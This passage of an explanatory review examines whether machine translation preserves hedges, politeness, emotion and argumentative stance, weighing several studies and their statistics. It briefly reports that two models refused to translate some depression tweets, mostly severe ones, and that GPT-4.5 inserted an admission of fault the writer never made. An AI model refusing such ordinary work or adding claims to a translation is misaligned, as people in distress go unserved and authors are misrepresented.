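If Japanese readers behaved like English ones, the extra hedges would make them more cautious, and they would rely on only 46 answers. But Japanese readers are more willing to rely on each kind of answer, which cancels out the effect of the extra hedges. If a fifth of the answers were wrong regardless of the wording, readers in both languages would rely on about 11 wrong answers in every hundred.

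Rathi and colleagues argue that something like this happens in practice. Their measure of overreliance risk cannot show it alone, because it covers only strongly worded answers and ignores how often a model gives them. That frequency can matter a great deal. GPT-4o's Mandarin answers were strongly worded 80% of the time, and 18% of those were wrong, so about 14 in 100 answers were both strongly worded and wrong, compared with about five in 100 in English.

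The higher risk in Japanese is due more to the model's errors than to readers' reliance. For GPT-4o, the risk was 1.57 times the English risk. Errors account for a factor of 1.32 and reliance for a factor of 1.19.

People may learn from experience to discount hedges. Schuster and Degen, in *I know what you're probably going to say*, studied how listeners adapt to speakers who use uncertainty expressions differently. *Semantic-pragmatic adaptation*, a dissertation on such experiments, reports that brief exposure to a speaker changed what listeners expected that person to mean by words such as "might" and "probably". Years of hearing polite hedges could have the same effect on a larger scale, though these experiments did not test that. Readers could also learn the habits of a particular translation model, so the effect of a hedge might change after the first few translated letters.

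Newer research suggests that adjusting a model's hedging in one language can change it in others. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on stories that called for either a confident or an uncertain answer. In Chinese and Italian, the model did well on the confident stories but was often too sure on the uncertain ones. The researchers then strengthened 20 internal features they had linked to uncertainty in English. Accuracy on the uncertain stories rose from 44% to 57% in Italian and from 64% to 71% in Chinese. A developer could therefore make a model hedge more in several languages at once, but readers of those languages might not respond to the hedges in the same way.

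### "Probable" in accounting standards

International accounting standards use words such as "probable" and "remote" to set rules for uncertain events. For instance, a company may have to record a loss from a lawsuit only if its accountants consider the loss probable. If German accountants understand the translated word differently from American accountants, two companies in the same position could publish different accounts.

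Doupnik and Richter (2003), in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, asked American and German-speaking accountants what percentage they associated with phrases that express uncertainty. Some of the German speakers read the phrases in English and others read German translations. The researchers called it a culture effect when Americans and German speakers gave different numbers for the same English phrase, and a translation effect when German speakers who read the English phrase gave different numbers from those who read its translation.

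For "virtually certain", the Americans gave an average of 91.75%. German speakers who read the same English words gave 86.24%, but those who read *so gut wie sicher* gave 91.87%. The culture effect was about −5.5 points and the translation effect about +5.6, so they cancelled out. The same happened with "remote".

A simpler explanation may be that the German speakers, who were reading a foreign language, chose less extreme numbers when they were unsure of a word. That would produce both effects. It also fits the answers of 31 German speakers who rated both versions. Eight pairs of phrases differed significantly, and in each the German phrase got the more extreme number.

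But reading in a foreign language cannot explain the differences that remained when each group read its own language. The Americans and Germans disagreed significantly about eight pairs, including both German translations of "expected". The translators had also used three versions of "no longer probable", and only *voraussichtlich nicht mehr* matched the American reading. For "probable" and "likely", however, the study found no significant difference between the English originals and the German versions.

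Accountants in different countries also interpret probability terms differently. According to Disclosure Hub's *Eye of the beholder* (2016), Korean accountants required a significantly higher probability than Australian ones before calling something "probable". In *Effects of Translation on Probability Judgments*, accounting students in Taiwan interpreted nearly half of the probability expressions differently after translation. The size of the effect depended on the students' knowledge of accounting and English.

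### "Likely" in Mandarin

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines "likely" as a probability above 66%. Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013), in *Lost in translation? Interpretations of the probability phrases*, surveyed students and then people in public parks in Britain and China, asking what number they associated with each of the IPCC's probability terms without showing them the definitions. In both Chinese groups, the median for *kěnéng*, the IPCC's translation of "likely", was 50%, the same as for "about as likely as not". British readers' estimates also often fell outside the official ranges, but Chinese readers' estimates were further off.

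The IPCC's Chinese report mistranslated "unlikely" as a phrase meaning "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students gave the phrase a probability of zero.

*Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (Rakotondravony, Ding and Harrison, 2022) used a different method and found a similar problem. Fifty native speakers of each of five languages coloured squares in a grid of 100 to show the chance that a phrase described. Mandarin speakers coloured 22 fewer squares for *kěnéng* than English speakers did for "probable".

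The study also found a gap of 20 points between "likely" and French *possible*, and one of 26 points between "likely" and German *möglich*. These gaps are weaker evidence of national habits, since both words are closer to English "possible". The researchers had already paired the more obvious translations of "likely", *probable* and *wahrscheinlich*, with English "probable", and neither differed significantly from it.

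Differences between individuals can matter more than differences between languages. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) surveyed 881 people and found that their average interpretations of the Dutch phrases fell within the range other studies had found for English. But individual answers "differed enormously", so even a well-chosen phrase will mislead some readers.

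### What a translator would need to know

For readers of a translation to rely on a claim as much as readers of the original do, the translator would need to know how sure the writer seems to readers of the original, and which phrase gives the new readers the same impression. Rakotondravony and colleagues suggest matching phrases by the numbers people attach to them, which would rule out *kěnéng* for the IPCC's "likely". But those numbers depend on the subject. Harris and colleagues cite research in which people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was very bad. A table of equivalents based on a game with coloured squares might therefore fail for a cancer diagnosis.

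Knowing when writers use a phrase also doesn't show how readers will understand it. In the study with the grids, people tended to draw an extreme chance when given a phrase such as "almost no chance", but used the same phrase to describe less extreme chances. Language models learn mainly from what people write, so they may be better at copying how often Japanese writers hedge than at predicting what Japanese readers will conclude. Asking a model to estimate a hedge's effect on readers is also risky. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models interpreted probability words much as people do, but their interpretations shifted with what the model already believed about the statement.

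An author who can supply numbers avoids much of this problem. Budescu (2016), a psychologist who studies how people read the IPCC's reports, proposed printing a range beside each word, such as "likely (65%–75%)". Fordham Now reports that adding numbers brought the interpretations of readers in different countries and languages closer together, and doubled the rate of correct interpretations for the most extreme words. A translator can't add numbers alone, because if the doctor wrote only "probably", writing "70%" would be inventing a medical opinion. She could ask the doctor for a number or add a note about the hedge.

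The translator would also need to know why readers rely on a statement. The studies of accountants and climate reports measured what probability people understood, but not what they would do. Rathi and colleagues asked people whether they would use an answer, but not how sure they thought the AI was. Researchers could measure both understanding and reliance using the same letter. They could give English patients the original and Japanese patients several translations, with an unhedged version in each language for comparison.

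## Whether translation keeps emotion, politeness and formality

Readers of a translation may misjudge the writer's tone as well as their certainty, finding a polite request abrupt or an angry complaint calm. In the courtroom experiments, even small changes in politeness affected how mock jurors rated a witness. Politeness is hard to compare between languages because they express it so differently. An English speaker may write "please" where a Japanese speaker changes the verb ending, so counting polite words would show very little.

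### Scoring each language by its own standards

Havaldar and colleagues dealt with this by measuring how a text sounds to native speakers of its language. They calculated their style alignment score in four steps.

1. They collected texts that native speakers had already rated. For politeness they used messages between Wikipedia editors in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. They also used social media posts rated for intimacy (how emotionally close the writer and reader seem) and Yahoo Answers posts rated for formality.
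2. They trained a separate scorer for each language and style, 14 in all. The Japanese politeness scorer learned only from Japanese messages, so that it would not apply English standards to them.
3. They had a model translate the texts, then scored each original with the scorer for its language and each translation with the scorer for the new language.
4. They calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores:

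A = r(C₁(X), C₂(T(X))),

where X is the whole set of texts. A score of 1 means that the translations' scores rise exactly in line with the originals', and 0 means that the two are unrelated. In practice even a perfect translator would score below 1, because the scorers make mistakes. The politeness scorers' typical error was 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Google Translate did best, with an average score of 0.58 across all styles and language pairs, so the style of the original accounts for only about a third of the variation in the style of the translations. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 11B scored slightly lower, while Gemma 7B and the translation model NLLB-1.3B did much worse. The language models all date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

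Havaldar and colleagues report that alignment was worst in translations into languages they call "non-Western" (Japanese, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese). GPT-4's average scores fit this pattern less closely.

| GPT-4 translating into | Politeness | Intimacy | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.56 | 0.62 | – |
| French | – | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Italian | – | 0.49 | 0.51 |
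| Portuguese | – | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Japanese | 0.39 | – | – |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.28 | – |

The results for politeness in Japanese and intimacy in Chinese fit the claim. But GPT-4 kept politeness almost as well in Chinese as in Spanish, and it kept formality better in Portuguese than in English or French. The Portuguese intimacy scorer made larger errors than the other intimacy scorers, which could have lowered the Portuguese intimacy result.

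CometKiwi and GEMBA did not detect these losses, although their scores correlated well with each other (about 0.65 or higher). CometKiwi's correlation with style alignment was −0.55 for Google Translate and −0.22 for GPT-4. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between standard metrics and cultural meaning, which a word-for-word translation of an idiom can lose.

### What a correlation misses

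Besides ignoring a shift that affects every text equally, a correlation can hide a flattening of style. Suppose three translators each translate the same four messages, with these politeness scores (invented for illustration):

| | Original | Ruder | Flatter | Uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| Message 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Message 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
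| Message 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average size of change | – | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Correlation with the original | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The second translator made the rude messages more polite and the polite ones ruder, yet his correlation is perfect, like the first translator's. The third has the lowest correlation, although his changes were on average half as large as the first translator's.

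Researchers therefore also need the average score, to detect a shift in one direction, and the standard deviation, to detect whether the translator has pulled the scores towards the middle.

### Whether translations are more neutral

Havaldar and colleagues found that politeness scores varied less among messages translated from English than among messages written by native speakers. The standard deviations for the native speakers' messages were 0.23 in Spanish, 0.20 in Japanese and 0.20 in Chinese, compared with 0.17, 0.09 and 0.13 for translations into those languages. Very rude and very polite messages were rare among the translations. The researchers conclude that models bias translations towards a neutral style.

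This comparison is not enough to support that conclusion, because different people wrote the two sets of messages. If the English-speaking editors wrote mostly moderate messages, a perfect Japanese translation would be moderate too. The right baseline is the spread of the English originals. If that was 0.20, a spread of 0.09 in Japanese would be a large loss, but if it was 0.10, translation would have hardly changed the spread.

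The scorers could also have created part of the gap. A program that predicts ratings usually plays safe and guesses near the middle, so its predictions vary less than people's ratings do. For a well-fitted scorer, the expected spread is

√(spread of the ratings² − typical error²).

For Spanish, this is √(0.23² − 0.164²), or about 0.16. The same calculation gives 0.12 for Japanese and 0.14 for Chinese, not far from the 0.09 and 0.13 found in the translations. If the figures for native messages come from people's ratings and those for translations come from the scorers, the scorers alone could explain most of the gap.

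Better evidence comes from having GPT-4 translate the same English messages in two ways. With a plain prompt, the standard deviations of the scores in Spanish, Japanese and Chinese were 0.14, 0.10 and 0.10. With RASTA, a method for preserving style, they were 0.18, 0.13 and 0.15. The originals and the scorers were the same, so the difference must come from the translations. Either the plain prompt reduced the variation in style between messages or RASTA exaggerated it.

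Individual examples suggest that translation can make a message's tone more neutral. Native speakers rated one irritated Japanese message at 0.25 for politeness, and GPT-4's plain English translation scored 0.566. But not every change is toward neutral. A very informal Portuguese comment warned a woman not to expect a man to leave his partner for her. GPT-4's translation began "Don't be under the illusion", and the formality score rose from 0 to 1.

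Models may tend toward tidy, standard writing, which would explain both changes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a safety filter, notes that newer models turn slang and terse internet requests into clean, formal prose unless told otherwise. This is an observation from the developers' work, not a measured result. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) reports something similar for speech. Across eight languages, nearly every system preserved meaning better than it preserved hesitations and other disfluencies.

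In *Casual as an Anchor* (2026), GPT-4o often softened the sentiment of English texts when it made them more formal. A translator who makes an angry complaint more formal may therefore also weaken the anger without meaning to.

### Emotion after a round trip

Wiśniewski and Czudy (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether small models preserve particular emotions. They took 7,386 English Reddit comments that people had labelled with 22 emotions, such as anger, remorse and gratitude. EuroLLM, Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, each with eight or nine billion parameters, translated the comments into German, French, Spanish, Italian or Polish and then back into English.

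The researchers trained classifiers to recognize the emotions and compared their F1 scores before and after translation. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a classifier misses an emotion or wrongly detects one. The average drop was 2.9 to 4.9 points, depending on the model, the prompt and the classifier. With the best combination of the three, scores fell least for Spanish and most for Polish.

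The loss for anger was much larger than the average. In the best combination, the F1 score for anger fell from 57 to about 47, while the score for fear barely changed. Small drops for some other emotions are less reassuring. For example, the classifier scored only 24 for "realization" in the original comments, so that score could not have fallen much after translation.

The test is also better at detecting a change from one emotion to another than a change in an emotion's strength. If a joyful comment becomes less joyful in translation, its emotion still counts as preserved as long as the classifier detects joy. The researchers had removed comments labelled as neutral, so the classifiers were not trained to identify them.

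Some losses were unrelated to tone. One comment containing the words "Sad" and "RIP" came back from Polish as "Garden RIP". *Sad* is the Polish word for an orchard. EuroLLM probably left the English word in its Polish translation, then read it as Polish when translating back. If so, a Polish reader would also have taken the word to mean an orchard.

Wiśniewski and Czudy also asked the models to preserve the "emotions, tone, and intensity" of the text. This changed the wording of 28–71% of the comments, but it improved EuroLLM's results by about a tenth of a point and made the other two models' results slightly worse. One comment was translated as "I'm so nervous!" with the basic prompt and "I am so angry!" with the prompt about emotion, possibly because the Polish word *zdenerwowany* can mean either.

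### Emotion in fiction

*Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) tested whether literary translators restore lost emotion when they correct a machine's draft, a process called post-editing. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a Mistral model translated 121 passages from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake* into Italian, and professional literary translators edited the results. The researchers counted the words in each version that appear in an Italian emotion lexicon and compared each version with a published human translation.

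They conclude that editing brought the machine translations closer to the human one. The raw counts support this only weakly. Emotion words made up 33.3% of the human translation, 31.4–33.0% of the machine translations and 32.4–32.7% of the edited ones. Editors added emotion words to all three versions but also made the texts longer, so the share of emotion words fell slightly for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

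The researchers also scored how strongly the words in each sentence were associated with emotion, and checked whether the most intense sentences in the human translation were about as intense in the other versions. The machine translations matched 38–46% of these sentences. After editing, the share was 62% for GPT-3.5, 54% for GPT-4 and 31% for Mistral. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that the editors of Mistral's translations were too busy correcting errors to attend to emotion.

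That is plausible, but the sample is too small to show it. The paper reports 20 intense sentences, but its percentages fit a total of 13. With either total, Mistral's decline after editing is two sentences. The baseline is also one translator's Italian rather than Atwood's English, so a machine translation would have lost points for being closer to Atwood's text than the human translation was.

In a larger test, two small systems translated a million words or word fragments of Italian science fiction into English. Both translations contained more emotion words than the originals, and the two systems differed most in highly emotional passages. The increase may partly be due to the lexicon used to count them, which was built for English and later adapted to other languages, so it may cover more emotion words in English than in Italian.

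### Depression and irony in Greek and Bengali

In *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation*, Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked whether emotion is harder to preserve between distant cultures. They use "label drift" for a change in the category a text belongs to, such as from mild to severe depression. They used six systems, including Google Translate and Claude Sonnet 4, to translate English tweets labelled for four levels of depression or four kinds of irony, with product reviews as a less culturally sensitive comparison. The texts were translated into Bengali and Greek, which the researchers considered culturally closer to English than Bengali.

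Three language models then labelled each translation, and the researchers compared the majority label with the original. With a plain prompt, the labels matched for 78–89% of the severely depressed tweets but only 47–59% of the mildly depressed ones. For the "other irony" category, they matched at most 4% of the time. For positive and negative product reviews, they matched about 90% of the time or more.

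These figures do not isolate the effect of translation, because the labelling models might have disagreed with the original labels even on the English tweets. The results for "other irony" suggest they would have, since systems as different as NLLB and Claude all seemed to lose almost every example. Kabir and colleagues report no baseline in which the same models label the English tweets. If those models matched 55% of the mild labels in English and 52% in Bengali, translation would have reduced agreement by three percentage points, not 48.

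The comparison between Greek and Bengali is more useful, because the tweets and the labelling models were the same. For irony, the Greek translations' labels matched the original tweets' labels slightly better than the Bengali translations' labels did, by 0.039 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For depression, the difference was 0.001. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that cultural similarity is a "crucial determinant" of whether labels stay the same after translation. Even the small difference for irony might only mean that the models label Greek more accurately than Bengali.

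Kabir and colleagues also told the models to translate as if they were a married, middle-class man from the relevant country. Agreement with the original labels fell very slightly. Native speakers found that these translations could turn "I feel uneasy" into "this is driving me crazy", or replace "suicide" with "dark thoughts". A counsellor who read them might overestimate someone's distress or miss a suicide risk.

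Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 refused to translate some of the tweets, and about 60% of the depression tweets they refused were in the severe category. A mental health service that relied on such a system could miss messages from the people who most needed help.

### Why the results differ

Wiśniewski and Czudy found small losses, and Kabir and colleagues reported large ones. In *RUMBA* (2026), human raters gave machine translations 0.98 out of 1 for preserving tone. The results differ partly because the label drift study had no baseline and partly because the teams measured at different levels of detail. The raters in *RUMBA* could give only 0 or 1 and were told to give a 1 even if the tone was "somewhat diluted", so a furious complaint that sounded only annoyed in translation could still get a 1.

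Translation usually preserves the kind of emotion a text expresses, but it preserves the strength of that emotion less reliably. A company that sorts reviews into positive and negative can probably rely on translations, but one that uses them to decide which complaints are urgent should be more careful.

The studies also differ on the direction of the change. Havaldar and colleagues found flatter translations, while Castaldo and colleagues found extra emotion words. Both could be right, because a text can contain more emotion words and have less force. For example, many readers would find "I can't take this any more", which names no emotions, more desperate than "I feel sad, worried and upset". An older study, *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation* (Hartung, Herygers and colleagues, 2023), found that three translation systems often changed sentiment scores, but in no consistent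 direction.

### Showing the model how native speakers write

Havaldar and colleagues propose a remedy called RASTA (Retrieval-Augmented STylistic Alignment), which gives the model examples of native writing with the right degree of politeness. It finds these examples using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts have similar numbers. For a rude English message being translated into Japanese, the method works as follows.

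1. Average the embeddings of rude messages by native Japanese writers. Do the same for Japanese translations of rude English messages.
2. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, v, represents how native rudeness differs from translated rudeness.
3. Add v to the embedding of the new English message, and find the five native Japanese messages closest to the result.
4. Put those five messages in the prompt, state how polite the original is on a scale from 0 to 1, and ask the model to match it.

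The researchers compared RASTA with two prompts. One simply asked for a translation, and the other told the model to preserve the style and warned that a word-for-word translation might not preserve it. The table gives the average style alignment scores.

| | Plain prompt | "Preserve the style" | RASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, politeness | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, intimacy | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
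| GPT-4, formality | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, politeness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, intimacy | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, formality | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

For GPT-4, the instruction alone produced most of the improvement in intimacy and more than half of the improvement in formality. RASTA helped most with politeness in Japanese, where the score rose from 0.39 with the plain prompt to 0.55 with the instruction and 0.70 with RASTA. GPT-4's scores for general translation quality hardly changed.

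Llama's style improved, but its GEMBA score for the formality texts fell from 93 to 73 out of 100 because it copied information from the examples into its translations.

The instruction alone did not help Llama much, and it lowered two of the three scores. This fits the results of Wiśniewski and Czudy, whose emotional prompt did little for models of a similar size. Larger models may be better at following a general request about tone. Telling models to imagine a married man did not help even large ones, but that required adopting a new voice rather than keeping the writer's.

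It is unclear how much of RASTA's advantage comes from the examples, because its prompt also gave the model a score for the style of the original, which the simpler instruction did not. A fair test would include the score in both prompts. Outside an experiment, someone would have to supply that score, probably by running a scorer on every message.

Bilingual people preferred RASTA by a modest margin. For each of six languages, three bilinguals compared 30 RASTA translations with translations from the "preserve the style" prompt. A majority of the raters chose RASTA for 55 of the 90 politeness texts and 57 of the 90 formality texts. The raters agreed only weakly with one another, so many of the differences were probably slight or a matter of taste.

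*HaloGuard 1.0* uses a simpler method that needs no examples. The model must first describe the register, tone and voice of the original, then translate it without making it more formal or "improving" it. If the model describes a sarcastic message as friendly, a reviewer can see the mistake without knowing the target language.

### Polite requests in Japanese

A model translating into Japanese often has to choose a level of politeness that the English does not specify. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes that systems translating from English often sound too casual or misuse honorifics (respectful forms). Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) examined this in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, using five emails from American employees to a supervisor: a request for a deadline extension, a declined invitation, a disagreement with a timeline, an apology for an error and a thank-you.

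GPT-4.5 translated each email with three prompts. The first asked only for a Japanese translation. The second explained that a subordinate was writing to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a respectful tone. The third added a description of Japanese business etiquette.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the first names and added a polite suffix such as *-san*. With the second, it switched to surnames, and with the third, it addressed the supervisor by surname and job title. Translations from the two longer prompts also contained about twice as many intensifiers as the original emails, mostly to strengthen thanks and apologies.

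Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations on a scale from 1 to 7. For appropriate tone, the simplest prompt averaged 5.52 and the two longer prompts averaged 5.72 and 5.83. Both longer prompts did significantly better than the simplest one, but not significantly differently from each other. Willingness to do what the email asked rose from 5.41 to 5.55 and 5.64, and only the increase from the first prompt to the third was significant. Even the simplest prompt's translations scored well above the midpoint of the scale, so the longer prompts mostly refined translations that were already acceptable.

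The raters saw only the Japanese, so they judged whether an email suited the situation, not whether it was faithful to the original. This matters for the request for an extension, in which the American writer explained that a colleague's dashboard was out of date. With the longest prompt, GPT-4.5 added 私の確認不足, "my failure to check properly", which the writer had not admitted.

Changing a first name to a surname can be a good example of effect equivalence, because each form is normal in its own country. The added confession changes what the employee said. It might please the supervisor but harm the employee, who would be unlikely to notice it if she could not read Japanese. A safer prompt might ask for Japanese forms of address and politeness while forbidding new facts, admissions or promises. To test this prompt, researchers would need bilingual raters to compare the translation with the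 original and Japanese readers to judge its tone.

Tenzer and colleagues had two people code the language of the emails by hand, which took about 50 hours. Simple rules could speed up part of this work in languages that mark politeness in their grammar. *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car assistants, found that LLM judges often confused neighbouring levels of politeness in Korean. When the researchers added a program that checked verb endings, average agreement with human raters rose from 0.69 to 0.94. Such a program can identify formal endings but can't determine whether the writer meant to apologize.

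## Whether translation keeps the author's position and the force of an argument

A translation can keep a writer's tone and still misrepresent the argument. It may change the stance, so that the writer seems to support the other side. It may lose the logical connections, which words such as "therefore" and "even so" usually mark. It may also keep the stance and the logical connections but persuade fewer readers.

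Suppose someone writes to a Spanish newspaper about a street the council has closed to traffic. A close English translation would be: "Closing Calle Mayor to cars has cost the shops some trade. Even so, there have been no accidents since, so the council should not reopen it." Here are three worse translations.

| Translation | What it loses |
|---|---|
| "Closing Calle Mayor to cars has cost the shops some trade. Even so, there have been no accidents since, so the council should reopen it." | Stance. The writer now wants the cars back, apparently because the danger has passed. |
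| "Closing Calle Mayor to cars has cost the shops some trade. There have been no accidents since. The council should not reopen it." | Logical connections. The reader has to work out that the writer admits a drawback and thinks safety outweighs it. |
| "The closure of Calle Mayor to vehicular traffic has occasioned a certain loss of trade. Even so, subsequent accidents number zero, so the council should not reopen it." | Persuasive effect, probably. The position and the reasoning are intact, but the letter now sounds like an official report. |

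A bilingual checker can find a missing "not" or "even so" by comparing the texts, but a researcher has to test a stiff translation on readers to learn whether it persuades fewer people. A translation should also keep the author's degree of certainty, because changing "should not" to "perhaps should not" weakens a recommendation without reversing it.

### Counting the texts that change sides

McNemar's test, one of two that Shafiabadi and Yvon adapted for stance, looks for a directional shift. Let b be the number of texts that move from "for" to "against" in translation, and c the number that move the other way. The test statistic is

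χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If neither direction is more likely, each change is like a coin toss, and b and c should be about equal. Luck alone then gives a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose a model translates 400 opinion articles, and 30 move to "against" while 12 move to "for". Then

χ² = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 18² / 42 ≈ 7.7,

so luck is an unlikely explanation. If 30 articles moved each way, χ² would be 0, although the model would have changed the stance of 60 articles (15%) instead of 42 (10.5%).

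The model with more errors passes the test because its errors cancel out in the total. As with errors in certainty, a columnist whose article changed sides is still misrepresented, so a study should report the share of texts that changed as well as χ². The scattered sentiment changes that Hartung and colleagues found are closer to the 30–30 case.

A high χ² does not prove that a model favours one side. Suppose 350 of the 400 articles are "for" and 50 are "against", and the model reverses the position of 10% of each group. It changes 35 articles from "for" to "against" and five from "against" to "for", which gives a χ² of 22.5. Readers would get a skewed picture, but only because there were more "for" articles to reverse.

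The other test that Shafiabadi and Yvon adapted, the two-proportion z-test, can help here. It compares a percentage p₁ in a group of n₁ texts with a percentage p₂ in a group of n₂:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the percentage in the two groups combined. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant by the usual standard. In the lopsided collection, the model reversed 10% of each group, so z is 0. In the 30–12 example, if the original articles were evenly divided, the model reversed 15% of the "for" articles and 6% of the "against" articles. That gives a z of 2.9, which suggests that it does treat the two sides differently.

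The result of a z-test depends on which percentages the researcher compares. In the same example, the share of "for" articles falls from 50% to 45.5%, and a z-test on those two figures gives a z of only 1.3. This comparison treats the originals and their translations as unrelated collections, so it misses a shift that McNemar's test detects.

Shafiabadi and Yvon first tried the tests on translations they had deliberately distorted to different degrees, because nobody knows in advance how many stances a real translation has changed. The results varied with the degree of distortion. They then applied their method to twelve multilingual models and found that none reliably preserved stance in every language direction they tested.

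This standard is demanding because a model that translates well from French to English but badly from English to French fails it. Some failures could also be false alarms. An unbiased translator tested in 20 directions would have a 64% chance of at least one significant result, unless the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. Luck is a less convincing explanation when all twelve models fail. Even so, most individual texts could have kept their stance.

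### Open and implied positions

Older evidence suggests that most translations keep the author's position. In *Multilingual Argument Mining*, Toledo-Ronen, Orbach and colleagues (2020) took 210 short English arguments on 15 controversial topics, such as whether to ban algorithmic trading. Native speakers and a machine translation system each translated the arguments into German and Italian. About ten people then judged which side each translation supported, and the researchers compared these judgements with earlier judgements of the English originals.

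The correlation was 0.98 for the human translations and 0.95–0.96 for the machine translations. If each of the 210 arguments were simply for or against, in equal numbers, a correlation of 0.95 would mean that only about five had changed sides. Systems have improved greatly since 2020, so a good current model should rarely reverse an argument this explicit.

The researchers also tested sentences from Wikipedia that offered evidence for or against a proposal. For these, the correlations fell to 0.80–0.88, and the human translators did no better overall than the machine. One such sentence describes a study that found no link between cannabis use and the later abuse of other drugs. A reader has to infer that this supports legalization, whereas "Cannabis can provide relief for a number of ailments" makes the position fairly plain. News articles also often imply a position, so a test on explicit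 arguments probably underestimates how often translation obscures the stance of a news report.

Moral language also seems to translate well. Skorski (2026), in *Does moral meaning survive translation between languages?*, used language models to translate about 50,000 Polish social media posts. Classifiers that detect moral values did almost as well on the translations as on the originals, with a difference in AUC of less than 0.02. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a post expressing a value above one that does not. The models had trouble with slang and cultural references. The result supports using translated posts to train classifiers, but translation could still shift the moral language in one direction without changing AUC much.

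These findings are consistent with those of Shafiabadi and Yvon, because a model can preserve the stance of most texts and still make most of its few errors in one direction. Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, had already proposed testing whether properties such as sentiment stay the same when a program translates or paraphrases a text, and found that many programs change them.

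The translation's style may also affect the classifier that assigns the labels. *The Devil is in the Details* (Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared machine translations of United Nations documents with the UN's official versions. The machine translations used fewer rare and specialized words, and a classifier trained on political conflict often sorted them slightly more accurately. If a stance classifier is also more accurate on plainer wording, it may give an original and its translation different labels even when the position has not changed.

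### Speeches in the European Parliament

The largest comparison of political translation measured quality instead of stance. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) collected 72,234 sentences from European Parliament speeches of 2009–2011, each in 21 languages, and kept 23,386 for testing. They had five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families translate the test sentences in all 420 language directions, then scored the output against the Parliament's own versions with BLEU and COMET.

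A BLEU score of 25 may be good for translations into Finnish and poor for translations into Spanish, so averaging the scores over languages would be misleading. Lerner and Yvon instead used a Borda count. They ranked the eight political groups by score within each translation direction, gave them from 0 points for the lowest to 7 for the highest, and averaged each group's points over the 420 directions. If a model translated every group equally well, each would average about 3.5.

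The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, with the groups arranged roughly from left to right.

| Political group | Points from BLEU | Points from COMET |
|---|---|---|
| European United Left/Nordic Green Left | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Liberals and Democrats | 4.73 | 5.16 |
| European People's Party | 4.65 | 5.81 |
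| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Europe of Freedom and Democracy | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Members without a group | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The Socialists, the Liberals and the centre-right People's Party ranked in the top three for translation quality with every model and both metrics. The United Left came last in nine of the ten combinations of model and metric. Quality did not rise or fall steadily from left to right. The Greens came fourth with BLEU but seventh with COMET.

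A Borda count doesn't measure the size of a difference. A group that led by a tenth of a point in every translation direction would get the full 7 points. For Llama 3.1 70B, the BLEU gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.9 points for translations into Romanian to 3.7 for translations into German. The source language mattered far more, as translations into English averaged 48.7 from Spanish and 33.2 from Lithuanian.

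The consistency across 420 directions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because each direction used the same speeches. If the United Left spoke more about subjects with difficult vocabulary, it would rank low in every direction. Lerner and Yvon found that topic and party each had a separate effect, so topic does not seem to be the full explanation. They advise "extreme caution" about automatic translation in political processes, and want human judges to confirm the results before anyone acts on them.

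In a later paper, *Sur l’équité politique des grands modèles de langue multilingues* (2026), Lerner and Yvon looked for the cause of this bias. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Models tended to translate a group's speeches worse when the reference translations of those speeches had higher perplexity. Across the eight groups, the correlation between perplexity and the Borda points ranged from −0.57 to −0.95 for models that had only been through pretraining (the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text). Lerner and Yvon conclude that the bias comes from pretraining and that later training hardly changes it.

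The results are compatible with that explanation, but long sentences and technical terms could also raise a speech's perplexity and make it harder to translate, whatever the speaker's politics. Perplexity also doesn't explain why the United Left came last. Given only the translated text, Llama 3.1 70B had slightly lower perplexity on the United Left's speeches than on the Liberals' (19.7 and 20.6), yet it translated the Liberals' speeches much better.

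### Whether a worse translation changes the stance

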